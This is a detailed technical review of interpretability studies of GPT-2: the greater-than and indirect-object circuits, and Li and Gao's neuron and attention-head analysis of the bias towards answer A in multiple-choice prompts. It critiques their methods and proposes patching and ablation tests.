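Seven heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1. They attend to the "32" and write a vector that the logit lens decodes as "32". The two tasks share L5H5 and L6H9, which are induction heads in the name circuit. MLP layers 8 to 11 then use the start year. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above it, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the fifty years after it, which limits the predicted length of the war. Layer 8 acts mainly through the later layers.

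No single neuron could do this, because its value vector is fixed and the valid years change with the start year. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10, the sum roughly favoured later years, although none of the ten did so alone. A single value vector could, however, in principle produce a constant preference for one token, such as " A".

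When only the circuit's paths received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7%, which the researchers put at 89.5% of the original. In the reverse test, the circuit received 1701 and the rest of the model received the real year. The difference was then −36.6%, meaning the model favoured years that were too early.

The circuit also worked on some other wordings. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about something that "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% on price ranges. But GPT-2 Small also used the circuit where it shouldn't have. Given the year something ended and asked for the year it started, it still predicted later years. With "1732 is smaller than 17", it needed the circuit but didn't use it, and repeated the 32 instead. The wording therefore strongly affects whether GPT-2 Small uses a mechanism it has.

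### What later studies changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the main route of the name circuit. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the directions that one head's weights write to with the directions that a later head's weights read from, without running any sentences through the model. They found a strong match between the S-inhibition head L8H10 and the queries of the name mover L9H6, as the circuit predicts. The circuit's details were less well supported, since in their replication L0H5 replaced L0H10 among the duplicate-token heads.

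*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small sets of directions that the models use for the task at two positions, the giver's second mention and the last token. In GPT-2 Small, removing the directions at the giver's second mention alone lowered the score to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, while removing those at the last token left it at 0.83. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the researchers had to remove the smallest such sets at both positions to get a comparable drop. The same two positions matter in all three models, but Wang and colleagues' findings about individual heads in GPT-2 Small may not hold in the larger models. Their own first look at GPT-2 Medium suggested more complex behaviour.

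*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) retests the compensation by other heads that makes ablations hard to interpret, swapping the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 at seven strengths. It excludes two backup heads, L9H0 and L9H7, because they are in the same layer as the swapped heads and so can't react to them. It treats the negative name mover L10H7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token that already occurs in the prompt. McDougall and colleagues had previously identified this role.

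Automatic methods can now search for the circuits behind both tasks at the level of single neurons. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained a mask that replaces the activations of parts of GPT-2 with those from an altered prompt.

| Share of GPT-2 that remained | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 23.6% (34) | 6.2% (9) |
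| MLP layers | 50% (6) | 50% (6) |
| MLP neurons | 26.4% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The head counts are not far from the 26 and 7 found by hand, though the heads may not be the same ones. Haider and colleagues write that most MLP layers are essential for the indirect object task and dispensable for greater-than. But in their results half the layers remain for each task, so only the neuron counts support a difference. The indirect object task does seem to need many MLP neurons, which the original circuit leaves out. However, the training also rewarded a wide margin for the correct answer, so the pruned model may have become better at the task instead of showing how the full model does it.

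The exact heads also depend on the training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the name task. With the threshold for sufficiency set at 0.9, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small needed three heads, and no pair scored above 0.466. Five models of the same design, trained by Stanford researchers from different random starting points, each needed only two. Three heads can be sufficient even if the model uses 26, so this doesn't refute the larger circuit. But it suggests that findings about a specific head, such as L8H1, apply to one set of weights and not to the GPT-2 design in general.

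A circuit's size and quality also vary with the prompts. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used path patching on subject-verb agreement. For the simplest sentences, 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with the full model's 70%. For the most complex mixture, 125 of the 144 heads reached only 80%, compared with the full model's 100%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically found name circuits on prompts with a different wording. It measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 normally means full recovery. A circuit with 5% of the model's connections, found on two-person sentences, scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones. Because it failed even on the sentences used to find it, the result is better evidence about such small automatic circuits than about the one found by hand.

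Newer methods such as *IBCircuit* (2026) still try to reproduce the hand-built circuits as a check. But *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) asks whether the name circuit also explains the model's errors. An 87% score on sentences that the model nearly always gets right can't answer that. The question is central to anchored bias, because every A in Li and Gao's data is an error.

### From the name to the letter

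Li and Gao turn the sentence about Lisa giving Rachel something into a multiple-choice question, with Lisa as option A, Rachel as option B, and "Answer:" at the end of the prompt. They write that GPT-2 "immediately fails" both tasks in this form, although GPT-2 Small answered A on fewer than half the prompts for each task. The two heads they associate with A in GPT-2 Small, L8H1 and L10H8, are not among the 26 heads in the name circuit.

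Even if that circuit worked perfectly at the final colon, it would output "Rachel" instead of the expected answer, "B", because a name mover that attended to "Rachel" in option B would copy the name. To output the letter, the network would also have to link the name to the letter beside it. The S-inhibition heads show that GPT-2 Small can use pointers to positions, but they use them to avoid a name, not to find the label beside one.

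The greater-than circuit is further from answering a multiple-choice question. It raises the scores of all years above 32 at once, so the model would still have to identify the one option whose year is late enough and then retrieve its letter.

We can only infer that this missing step explains the failure, because the studies of the two circuits used ordinary sentences, and Li and Gao didn't check whether the circuits still work in their prompts. The circuits might fail at an earlier step. The list of options repeats both names, so Rachel now occurs twice, and repeating the receiver's name misled GPT-2 Small in the test with "Mary had a good day". A name is also a less obvious continuation of "Answer:" than of "gave a drink to".

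A patching experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. It would use two prompts that differ only in the name of the giver. In the first, Lisa gives Rachel a bone, and in the second, Rachel gives it to Lisa. Option A is Lisa and option B is Rachel in both, so the correct letter changes from B to A. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the first, replacing the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads at the final colon with their outputs from the second. These heads are in layers 7 and 8, so later layers can still turn a name into a letter. The researcher then measures two logit differences, "Rachel" minus "Lisa" and B minus A.

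| Rachel minus Lisa | B minus A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The circuit finds the receiver, but the result doesn't reach the letters |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | These heads don't carry the receiver's identity in this format |
| Falls | Falls | The link to the letter exists, but the preference for A may outweigh it |

Only the first result would support the explanation that the step is missing. The same patch in the ordinary sentence should serve as a control, since it is known to shift the names there. If neither measure changed in the multiple-choice prompt, the researcher would have to patch the other heads too before concluding that the information is absent, because GPT-2 Small might use a different route when the sentence is part of a question.

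## The neurons that push towards A

To find out why GPT-2 writes A after "Answer:", which the circuits for names and years don't explain, Li and Gao started with the MLP layers. In their main results, they identify six neurons across the four models. Two of the six are in GPT-2 Small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons (12 layers of 3,072).

### MLP layers as memories

The search relies on a way of reading MLP layers set out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each neuron has a key as well as a value vector. The key is the neuron's set of input weights, and the activation depends on how well the vector x that reaches the layer matches it:

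k(n) = γ(x · key(n))

In GPT-2, the function γ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pulls negative ones close to zero. A key-value memory, a network component that compares an input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values, works in nearly the same way. The only difference is that a memory passes its matches through a softmax, so they add up to 1.

The 2020 paper conjectures that each key captures a pattern in the text so far, and that its value vector represents the tokens that follow this pattern. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the output of each MLP layer into the contributions of single value vectors, and found that these often promote tokens that people can recognise as one concept. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's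 output by almost 50%. This reading of MLP layers is still current. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now train for the same purpose.

If a neuron stores anchored bias in this sense, its value vector should favour A and its key should respond to something about multiple-choice prompts. A researcher can read the value vector directly from the weights, but has to observe the neuron on many kinds of text to learn what the key responds to.

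An MLP layer also adds an output bias, a vector that is the same for every prompt. This vector doesn't belong to any neuron, and Li and Gao leave it out of their formulas. It could in principle contribute a constant push towards A, which a search through neurons would miss.

### The search step by step

Li and Gao used only prompts that the model had answered with A. For each model, the procedure is as follows:

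1. Run the prompts and record the output of every MLP layer at the final position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each output, subtract the logit of the correct letter from the logit of A, and average the results for each layer. Choose the layers with the largest averages.
3. In the chosen layers, rank the neurons by |k(n)| · ‖v(n)‖, the size of the activation times the length of the value vector. Keep the top ten.
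4. Apply the logit lens to the output of each of these ten neurons and compute the same logit difference.
5. Keep the neurons whose difference is above 4, and count how often each one passes.

The ranking in step 3, which comes from Geva and colleagues, measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, regardless of direction. A neuron that adds a long vector unrelated to option letters therefore makes the top ten, while one that adds a shorter vector pointing straight at " A" may not. In Small's layer 9, the ranking removes 3,062 of the 3,072 neurons on every prompt. If hundreds of them each pushed slightly towards A, the search wouldn't find them. The greater-than circuit shows that missing such neurons can matter, since its neurons favour later years only when their contributions are added up.

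Li and Gao also report how often each MLP layer's logit difference exceeded 4, which roughly shows how far the chosen layers stand out.

| Model | Prompts searched | Chosen layers | Highest share among the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,567 | 9 (99.7%) | 7 (89.5%) |
| Medium | 3,371 | 20 (96.9%) | 15 (89.4%) |
| Large | 3,655 | 34 (95.4%) | 29 (60.6%) |
| XL | 3,122 | 37 (80.7%), 38 (72.9%), 44 (71.7%) | 45 (27.8%) |

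The chosen layers are clearly ahead of the rest in XL, but not in Small or Medium. Small's layer 8 exceeded 4 on 76.5% of prompts, more often than two of the layers that Li and Gao chose in XL, but in Small they looked for neurons only in layer 9. Their list for Small therefore contains strong neurons from that layer alone, and layers 7 and 8 may have similar ones.

All the chosen layers are in the later part of the network. Li and Gao link this to earlier findings that higher layers handle semantic concepts and complicated tasks. The method may also partly explain it, since the logit lens mostly misses the effects that early neurons have through later ones.

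### Why the last layers don't correct the answer

The last one or two MLP layers of each model favour the correct letter over A. Li and Gao explain that the push towards A has already built up over the earlier layers, and the final layers can't fully undo it.

Li and Gao compare only A with the correct letter, so their results don't show whether these layers identify the right answer. A layer that lowered A relative to every other letter would produce the same result without any information about which option is right. To distinguish these possibilities, they would have to compare the correct letter with the other wrong ones, such as B with C on the three-books question.

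The choice of prompts also affects this finding. The search included only prompts that GPT-2 answered with A, so it excluded any prompt on which the last layers' correction was large enough to change that answer. GPT-2 Small gave some other answer on 2,350 of the original 4,089 prompts, and the last layers may have made the difference on some of those.

### The neurons and their tokens

Li and Gao write 9,1853 for neuron 1853 of layer 9. The table lists the neurons in their main results. For each neuron, it gives the share of prompts on which the search detected it and the first five of the ten tokens that its value vector promotes most. The quotation marks show which tokens begin with a space.

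| Model | Neuron | Share of prompts | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,1853 | 100% | " The", " This", " A", " There", " It" |
| Small | 9,2859 | 61.8% | " A", " In", " The", " (", line break |
| Medium | 20,3713 | 79.3% | " a", " an", "a", "an", " another" |
| Large | 34,1541 | 100% | " A", "A", " An", " Aires", " Ae" |
| XL | 44,4967 | 98.0% | "A", " A", "a", "AIN", "aic" |
| XL | 38,4191 | 100% | " a", " an", "a", " of", "," |

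Li and Gao consider these lists proof that some value vectors store a "knowledge bias" from training, which becomes anchored bias when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. The lists show that the preferences are in the weights, but the preferences differ from neuron to neuron, and only some are closely related to the letter A.

Neuron 9,1853 promotes words that open English sentences. Its top ten tokens include " In", " We", " If", " When" and " An". It pushes " A" above " B" because "A" is a much more common first word, which supports the explanation that GPT-2's preference for option A comes partly from the use of "A" as an article. GPT-2 XL has a similar neuron, 37,423, which the search detected on 91.8% of prompts. Eight of its top ten tokens are also in the top ten for 9,1853.

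This neuron also can't explain why A beats every other token. Its value vector favours " The" and " This" even more than " A", so its direct effect is to narrow A's lead over "The". On the three-books question, "The" is the runner-up, only 0.67 behind. Removing 9,1853 would probably shrink A's lead over B but widen its lead over "The". Since a prompt counts as an example of anchored bias only if A is the top token, removing the neuron could make anchored bias more frequent. Li and Gao's measure doesn't capture this, because it compares A only with the correct letter.

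The article is even more prominent in Medium's 20,3713, whose top ten also include " something", " some" and " any", words that introduce a noun or stand in for one. XL's 38,4191 favours short function words and punctuation, and capital A isn't in its top ten. The search still detected this neuron on every prompt because its value vector ranks capital A well above the other option letters, regardless of A's rank in the whole vocabulary.

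Large's 34,1541 fits the letter A better. Apart from " A" and "A", its list contains beginnings and fragments of words, such as " Aires", "AAF", "Aim" and " Aus", which share the letter but not a meaning or grammatical role. XL's 44,4967 is similar, with "AIN", "aa" and "AAAA". These two neurons could contribute to a preference for A as a label, but promoting words that start with A is also useful in ordinary text, and nothing in the lists connects the neurons with answer options. The mixture of forms isn't strong evidence about their role either. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* pointed out that a neuron may favour several versions of a token simply because the model represents them with similar vectors.

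Two neurons in the longer list in Li and Gao's appendix suggest other explanations. Medium's neuron 20,1731, detected on 38.2% of prompts, favours " first", " First", " 1", " Firstly" and " begin". We would expect this of a neuron involved in choosing the first option, but also of one that starts numbered lists. The top ten tokens for XL's neuron 44,128 are all single capital letters, starting with " A", " C", " E" and " B". This neuron may help XL output a letter instead of a word, as this answer format requires.

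Other neurons in the appendix have no obvious connection with A. Small's 9,788, detected on half the prompts, favours " and", " in", " to" and " or". Large's 34,2103, detected on 70.1%, has "romeda", "maxwell", "lvl" and "amsung" in its top ten. A neuron's difference can exceed 4 because it raises A or because it lowers the correct letter, and the lists of favoured tokens don't show which tokens a neuron lowers.

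Li and Gao note that most of the tokens are stopwords, very common words such as articles and prepositions. They see this as consistent with earlier findings that stopwords and punctuation are common among the tokens that value vectors promote. But if such lists are common across the network, finding one in a strongly active neuron is weak evidence that the neuron has a special role in anchored bias.

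### A score that ignores activation

As printed, Li and Gao's formula scores each neuron on its own scale, whereas direct logit attribution uses the scale of the full residual stream, which all components share. To compare the two, let c = k(n) v(n) be the neuron's output, r the final residual stream and d the output vector for A minus the output vector for the correct letter. Leaving out the normalisation's trained weights, the scores are

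own scale: (c − mean of c) · d / (standard deviation of c)

shared scale: (c − mean of c) · d / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model's vectors have only four entries. One neuron has the value vector (1, −1, 1, −1), and d is (2, −1, 1, −1), so their dot product is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. A second neuron in the same layer has the opposite value vector, (−1, 1, −1, 1). The standard deviation of r is 10 throughout.

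| Output | Activation | Own scale | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, barely active | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| First neuron, active | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second neuron, active | 3 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Both active neurons together | 4 and 3 | 5 | 0.5 |

On its own scale, the first neuron scores 5 and passes the threshold of 4 whether or not it has a noticeable effect. On the shared scale, its contribution increases fortyfold when its activation does. Contributions on the shared scale can also be added (2 − 1.5 = 0.5), whereas scores of 5 and −5 on the neurons' own scales combine to 5.

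A reader raised the same issue in the discussion of *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, asking why the researchers hadn't used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The researchers replied that if two neurons point in the same direction, the one with the larger output has more effect on the logit.

Step 3 of Li and Gao's search mostly excludes barely active neurons, which would rarely be among the ten largest contributors in their layer. But this ranking doesn't measure how large a contribution is compared with the whole residual stream, and a neuron's score doesn't show whether it contributes 2 or 0.05 to the logit difference.

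Li and Gao's results suggest that they used each component's own scale, as printed in their paper. Checking their published code would settle the question. In GPT-2 Small, MLP layer 9 and seven attention heads each exceeded 4 on more than 90% of the prompts. The individual percentages imply that all eight did so at once on at least 83% of prompts. On a shared scale, these eight components would together add more than 32 to the logit difference on those prompts. The whole difference on the three-books question is 2.94, so the rest of the model would have to contribute about −29, which is possible but unlikely.

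Neuron 44,128 in XL provides another clue. On its own scale, a neuron has one fixed score for each correct letter, so whether it passes depends only on which letter is correct and whether the neuron is in the top ten. Among the option letters, this neuron's value vector favours A most and D least, so if the difference exceeds 4 for any letter, it does for D. If the correct letters are distributed in the searched prompts as they are in the full datasets, D is correct on about 22% of the searched prompts. The search detected the neuron on 22.7%. This could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the neuron was always in the top ten and passed only when D was correct.

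### How much a score above 4 means

If the value vectors were measured on their own scale, a detection rate of 100% for neuron 9,1853 would mean that the neuron was among the ten largest contributors in its layer on every prompt, and that its value vector always favours A over the correct letter by more than 4. Only the first part is a finding about how the neuron behaves on multiple-choice prompts. Since the second is a property of the weights, testing it on 1,567 prompts repeats the same few numbers and doesn't add independent evidence.

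The threshold of 4 also means little without a baseline. A value vector pointing in a random direction would score zero on average on the own scale, with a standard deviation about equal to the length of d. If that length were 2, about 2% of random vectors would score above 4. If it were 4, about 16% would. Real value vectors aren't random, but anyone with the model's weights could score all 3,072 neurons in layer 9 and count how many pass, without running a prompt. If many do, this would explain how a neuron like 34,2103 got onto the list.

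The detection rates for XL also show that a neuron's score can be a poor guide to what its layer does. Neuron 44,4967 passed on 98.0% of prompts, but the output of layer 44 as a whole exceeded 4 on only 71.7%. So on at least a quarter of the prompts, the neuron passed but its layer didn't. The other neurons in the layer must have diluted or counteracted its push towards A.

### What a causal test would add

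Li and Gao don't report ablating any of these neurons. They did change the value vectors to push the output towards the correct letter, but that is a different test, because it adds something new to the neuron's output instead of removing what was there.

The LessWrong post gives an example of a causal test of a single neuron, neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which promotes " an". The researchers first looked for a prompt on which the model would predict " an", and had to switch from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large to find one. In that prompt, someone picks an apple, and the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. The logit lens showed that the logit of " an" jumped relative to that of " a" after MLP layer 31. At this point the researchers had the same kind of evidence as Li and Gao have for their layers.

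They then patched activations from this prompt into a version with "lemon" instead of "apple", for which the model predicted " a". For each component, they measured how much of the original difference between " an" and " a" came back:

recovery = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

Each term is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" in that run. Restoring all of MLP layer 31 recovered 49%, and restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful on this prompt.

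One prompt can't show what a neuron does in general, so the researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active neuron 892 was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations the top prediction was always " an". The relationship was noisy, perhaps because other neurons also promote " an". It was much weaker for a neuron they had chosen because it promotes " though". That neuron also promoted " however", so a neuron can promote other tokens even when its value vector strongly favours one.

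Neither kind of evidence exists for the neurons associated with anchored bias. To see what 9,1853 responds to, a researcher could run GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text and find where the neuron is most active. If these are mostly places where a new sentence is about to begin, then the neuron is active at the colon after "Answer" for the same reason, and not specifically because the prompt is multiple-choice. If it is much more active at colons that follow a list of lettered options than at other colons, Li and Gao's description would fit better.

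An ablation would show how much the neuron matters. The researcher would replace its activation at the final position with its average over ordinary text, let layers 10 and 11 recompute, and compare the logits of A, B and "The" before and after. It would be best to ablate 9,1853 and 9,2859 separately and then together, in case one makes up for the loss of the other. Ablating ten randomly chosen neurons with similarly large contributions would provide a control.

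Li and Gao searched only prompts that GPT-2 answered with A, so they also can't say whether the neurons behave differently when it gives another answer. If 9,1853 is just as active on the 2,350 prompts that Small didn't answer with A, its activity can't explain why Small answers A on some prompts and not others, although it might still add a constant push towards A on all of them. The same prompts would show whether the neuron pushes towards A when the model answers correctly. This comparison is easy for Small and feasible for XL, which gave another answer on 623 prompts. It is hardly possible for Large with these datasets, since only 30 of its 4,089 answers weren't A.

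## The attention heads that look at A, and the proposed circuit

If GPT-2 takes its A from the list of options, an attention head has to carry it to the final colon. Li and Gao therefore also searched the attention heads, then combined heads and MLP layers into what they call the full circuit of anchored bias.

### Two heads per model

For each head h, let r(h) be the vector that it adds to the residual stream at the final position. Li and Gao applied the logit lens to it and computed

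score(h) = LN(r(h)) · W_U[A] − LN(r(h)) · W_U[correct letter]

They averaged the scores over the five datasets and named the two heads that stood out in each model. The table also gives, from their circuit diagrams, the share of prompts on which each head scored above 4.

| Model | Heads named | Share of prompts above 4 | Heads with a higher share than both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | L8H1, L10H8 | 98.5%, 98.7% | L5H0 (100%), L6H9 (99.6%) |
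| Medium | L18H12, L20H5 | 99.5%, 98.8% | L2H11 (99.9%) |
| Large | L23H8, L30H0 | 94.9%, 93.9% | L28H11 (99.0%) |
| XL | L31H9, L34H14 | 99.9%, 99.9% | None |

As printed, this formula has the same normalisation problem as the one for neurons, so a head that writes almost nothing can score as high as one that decides the answer. The scores are still more informative for heads than for neurons, because a neuron always writes along the same line, while a head's output is a mixture of vectors from earlier tokens and its direction changes with the prompt. A head that scores above 4 on 98.5% of prompts writes in a direction that favours A on nearly all of them.

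Li and Gao also show where L8H1 and L10H8 attend on one indirect object prompt. In both heads, the final colon attends more to the option letter A than to B, the correct answer. They see this as consistent with the scores, but attention to A does not necessarily raise A's score. Repeating the copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers, with option letters in place of names, would show whether it does here.

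One prompt also can't show whether this attention explains the wrong answers. GPT-2 Small gave an answer other than A on 545 of the 1,000 indirect object prompts. If L8H1 and L10H8 attend to A just as strongly on those, their attention can't explain why the model chose A only on the other 455.

### What the same heads do elsewhere

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines the role of every head in GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers, measured how strongly each head writes each feature, and inspected the ten strongest features for every head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

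L8H1 is one of the few heads that may have only one role. All ten of its features describe the head attending to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raising the score of that word. Ten features can easily miss a second role, so L8H1 could also handle option letters. But copying prepositions is useful in ordinary text and has no obvious connection with multiple-choice questions. In the three-books prompt, it might even raise the score of "On", the third most likely token, which is a preposition from the start of the question. L10H8 isn't among the layer 10 heads that the researchers single out as having a recognisable role.

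L11H4 is a more obvious candidate. Nine of its ten features involve copying a single letter from earlier in the text, which a head would have to do to bring A from the list to the answer. It scored above 4 on 95.1% of Li and Gao's prompts, but they didn't examine it further.

L6H9 is an induction head, so at a colon it tends to attend to tokens that came after earlier colons. In the prompts that Li and Gao print on a single line, " A" comes directly after "Answer Choices:". An induction head could copy it from there even if the model doesn't treat it as the label of an option. This would fit the explanation that GPT-2 repeats what followed an earlier colon. A simple test would be to replace the colon after "Answer Choices" with a full stop and check whether L6H9's score falls.

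A head that favours a wrong answer may not be part of a mechanism for that answer. *Copy Suppression* describes an example from the same model, L10H7. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head consistently worked against the right answer, but one general role, copy suppression, explains 76.9% of its impact across text of all kinds.

L10H7 might work against the bias towards A. The letter A is in every prompt, and if earlier layers already predict it, this head should weaken that prediction. L10H7 doesn't appear in Li and Gao's diagram for GPT-2 Small, as we would expect if it weakens the prediction of A, because they selected heads that favour A.

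### What the swap equation exchanges

To test the heads, Li and Gao tried to make each one attend to the correct letter as strongly as it had attended to A. They describe this as swapping the attention weights of the two positions, but the equation they print describes a different operation.

Let w(j) be the weight that the head gives to position j, and u(j) the vector it would write if it gave that position all its attention. The head's output is the sum of the contributions w(j) u(j) over all positions. The printed equation swaps the whole contribution from A's position with that from the correct letter's position. This only reorders two terms in the sum, so the output stays the same.

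For example, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on A, 0.1 on B, and the rest on tokens that affect neither letter's logit. Full attention to A's position would add 5 to A's logit and 0 to B's, written as (5, 0), and full attention to B's position would add (0, 5).

| Version | From A's position | From B's position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 × (5, 0) = (3, 0) | 0.1 × (0, 5) = (0, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
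| Contributions exchanged, as printed | (0, 0.5) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.5) |
| Weights exchanged | 0.1 × (5, 0) = (0.5, 0) | 0.6 × (0, 5) = (0, 3) | (0.5, 3) |

The head favours A by 2.5 before the swap and still does after the printed version. Exchanging the weights makes it favour B by 2.5. In general, exchanging the weights changes the output by

(w(B) − w(A)) · (u(A) − u(B))

This is zero if the head attends equally to both letters, or if it writes the same thing from both positions.

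Other ways of programming the swap would also work, unlike the version in the printed equation, which has no effect. Exchanging the two attention scores before the softmax gives the same result as exchanging the weights, because the total that the softmax divides by doesn't change. Exchanging the vectors u(A) and u(B) while leaving the weights in place also gives that result.

Li and Gao can't have applied the equation literally to every head. They used only prompts that the model had answered with A, and A was never correct, so accuracy started at 0% and would have stayed there if the output hadn't changed. For one head, accuracy rose above 90%. Most likely they exchanged the weights, as their text says, and only the notation is wrong. Their published code could show whether this is right. Checking matters most for the heads where the swap did almost nothing, because a swap that never took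 effect would produce the same numbers.

### One head out of eight

Li and Gao report the results of the swap as percentages for each dataset. Multiplying these by the number of prompts gives roughly how many answers became correct for each head.

| Model | Head | Prompts answered A | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | L8H1 | 1,739 | 1 |
| Small | L10H8 | 1,739 | 1 |
| Medium | L18H12 | 3,744 | 1,186 |
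| Medium | L20H5 | 3,744 | 3 |
| Large | L23H8 | 4,059 | 6 |
| Large | L30H0 | 4,059 | 0 |
| XL | L31H9 | 3,466 | 12 |
| XL | L34H14 | 3,466 | 33 |

Only L18H12 made much difference, and most of its successes came from one dataset. The next table shows its accuracy on the 90% of prompts that Li and Gao used to locate and correct the bias and on the 10% they kept for checking.

| Dataset | Options | 90% split | 10% split |
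|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 92.47% | 90.72% |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 21.76% | 27.78% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 3.39% | 3.16% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 24.33% | 21.69% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 1.67% | 1.25% |

For the swap, the researcher has to look up the correct letter for every prompt, including those in the 10% split, to know which position should receive A's attention. The intervention on the smaller split uses nothing from the larger one. The 90.72% therefore comes from repeating the same swap on another 97 prompts, and doesn't show that a correction generalises to new questions.

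The accuracy figures therefore measure whether moving one head's attention to a chosen letter is enough to make GPT-2 Medium output that letter, not whether the model can find the right option. On the indirect object prompts, moving the attention is usually enough, and this is the study's clearest causal evidence about an attention head. B counted as correct only if the model ranked it above every other token in the vocabulary, so L18H12 seems to have a large influence on which of the two letters the model outputs.

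With two options, however, the correct letter is always B. Swapping the weights of A and B on every prompt, without reading the questions, would give the same 92.47%. The result may mean only that the answer flipped from A to B.

The datasets with more options could show whether the head carries any letter it attends to. On the logical deduction puzzles, a researcher could swap A's attention with that of another incorrect letter instead of the correct one. If GPT-2 Medium then answered with that incorrect letter, L18H12 would carry whichever letter it attends to. If the model gave the correct answer, the swap would only have weakened A and allowed some other preference to determine the answer. Li and Gao don't report this control, or what the model answered when the swap failed.

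They also don't explain why the same head corrects 92% of the answers on one dataset and 3% on another. L18H12 might give little weight to either letter on the greater-than prompts, so swapping the weights would hardly change its output. Or it might write just as strongly there, but the rest of the network might push harder towards A. Printing w(A), w(B) and the logit difference for each dataset would help to distinguish these explanations.

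Li and Gao conclude from the near-zero results that the heads matter less than the MLP layers, but the experiment is too weak to support that. First, it counts only complete successes, so it misses a swap that removes A's lead over B but leaves a word such as "The" as the top prediction. Second, it changes one head at a time, while dozens of others still favour A and may compensate, as the backup name movers do in the name circuit. Third, the swap can only redistribute what a head already writes, whereas their changes to the value vectors added a new push towards the correct letter. A fairer comparison would ablate heads and MLP layers in the same way and measure the logit difference each time.

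### Forty-four heads and every MLP layer

Li and Gao's diagrams of the "full circuit" show the heads and MLP layers of each model, each labelled with the percentage of prompts on which it scored above 4. Li and Gao say this threshold decides which components are included. The following component counts are taken from the diagrams.

| Model | Heads in the diagram | Share of all heads | MLP layers in the diagram | MLP layers at 0.0% |
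|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 44 | 31% | All 12 | 1 |
| Medium | 120 | 31% | All 24 | 2 |
| Large | 57 | 8% | All 36 | 7 |
| XL | 86 | 7% | All 48 | 13 |

Li and Gao can't have used the threshold of 4 to choose the MLP layers, since the diagrams include all of them, even those that almost never exceeded it. The last layer of GPT-2 Small exceeded it on 0.0% of prompts and favours the correct letter over A, so the diagram of the bias includes a layer that counteracts the bias. They seem to have applied a second cut-off to the heads without mentioning it, because every head in the four diagrams exceeded the threshold on at least 10% of prompts.

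A head can thus qualify by scoring above 4 on one prompt in ten. Nearly a third of the heads in Small and Medium qualify, but without a baseline we can't tell whether that is more than we should expect. The threshold may also be stricter for some models than for others, because the size of the scores depends on the model's output vectors for the letters. GPT-2 Large answers A far more often than Small does, but a much smaller share of its heads qualifies.

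The overlap with known circuits doesn't suggest a special group of heads either. Six of the 44 heads in Small's diagram also belong to the name circuit: L0H1, L0H10, L5H5, L6H9, L9H9 and L10H2. A random selection of 44 of the model's 144 heads would include about eight of the name circuit's 26 heads.

### From a list of parts to a mechanism

A circuit is a claim about how components work together, but Li and Gao measured each component separately. They didn't test the diagram for faithfulness, completeness or minimality, and they don't report measuring the connection between any two components.

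Many components can favour A without influencing one another. One head might copy the letter from the list, another might make words that open a sentence more likely, and a neuron might promote articles after any colon. All three would score above 4, but their outputs would be combined only in the final sum, so removing one would not change the other two. Li and Gao's score can't distinguish this from a chain in which the first component triggers the second, which triggers the third.

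The score also misses components that affect the output only through other components. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so a search for heads that directly favour one name would probably have missed them. If a similar head steers L8H1 or L10H8 towards the letter A, it may be missing from the diagram.

The proposed circuit's faithfulness would be easy to test on GPT-2 Small. A researcher would keep the 44 heads and the 12 MLP layers, replace the outputs of the other 100 heads with their averages over ordinary text, and measure the logit difference on the 1,739 prompts that the model answered with A. Several random sets of 44 heads should serve as a control. Even a random set might preserve much of the preference for A because every MLP layer stays in place, so the result would support the proposed circuit only if it preserved more of the preference than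 the random sets did.

The connections need a separate test. The measure that Yamagiwa and colleagues used to compare heads by their weights is a cheap way to choose which ones to try first. It gives each pair of heads the score

PK = cos² θ(1) + cos² θ(2) + ... + cos² θ(64)

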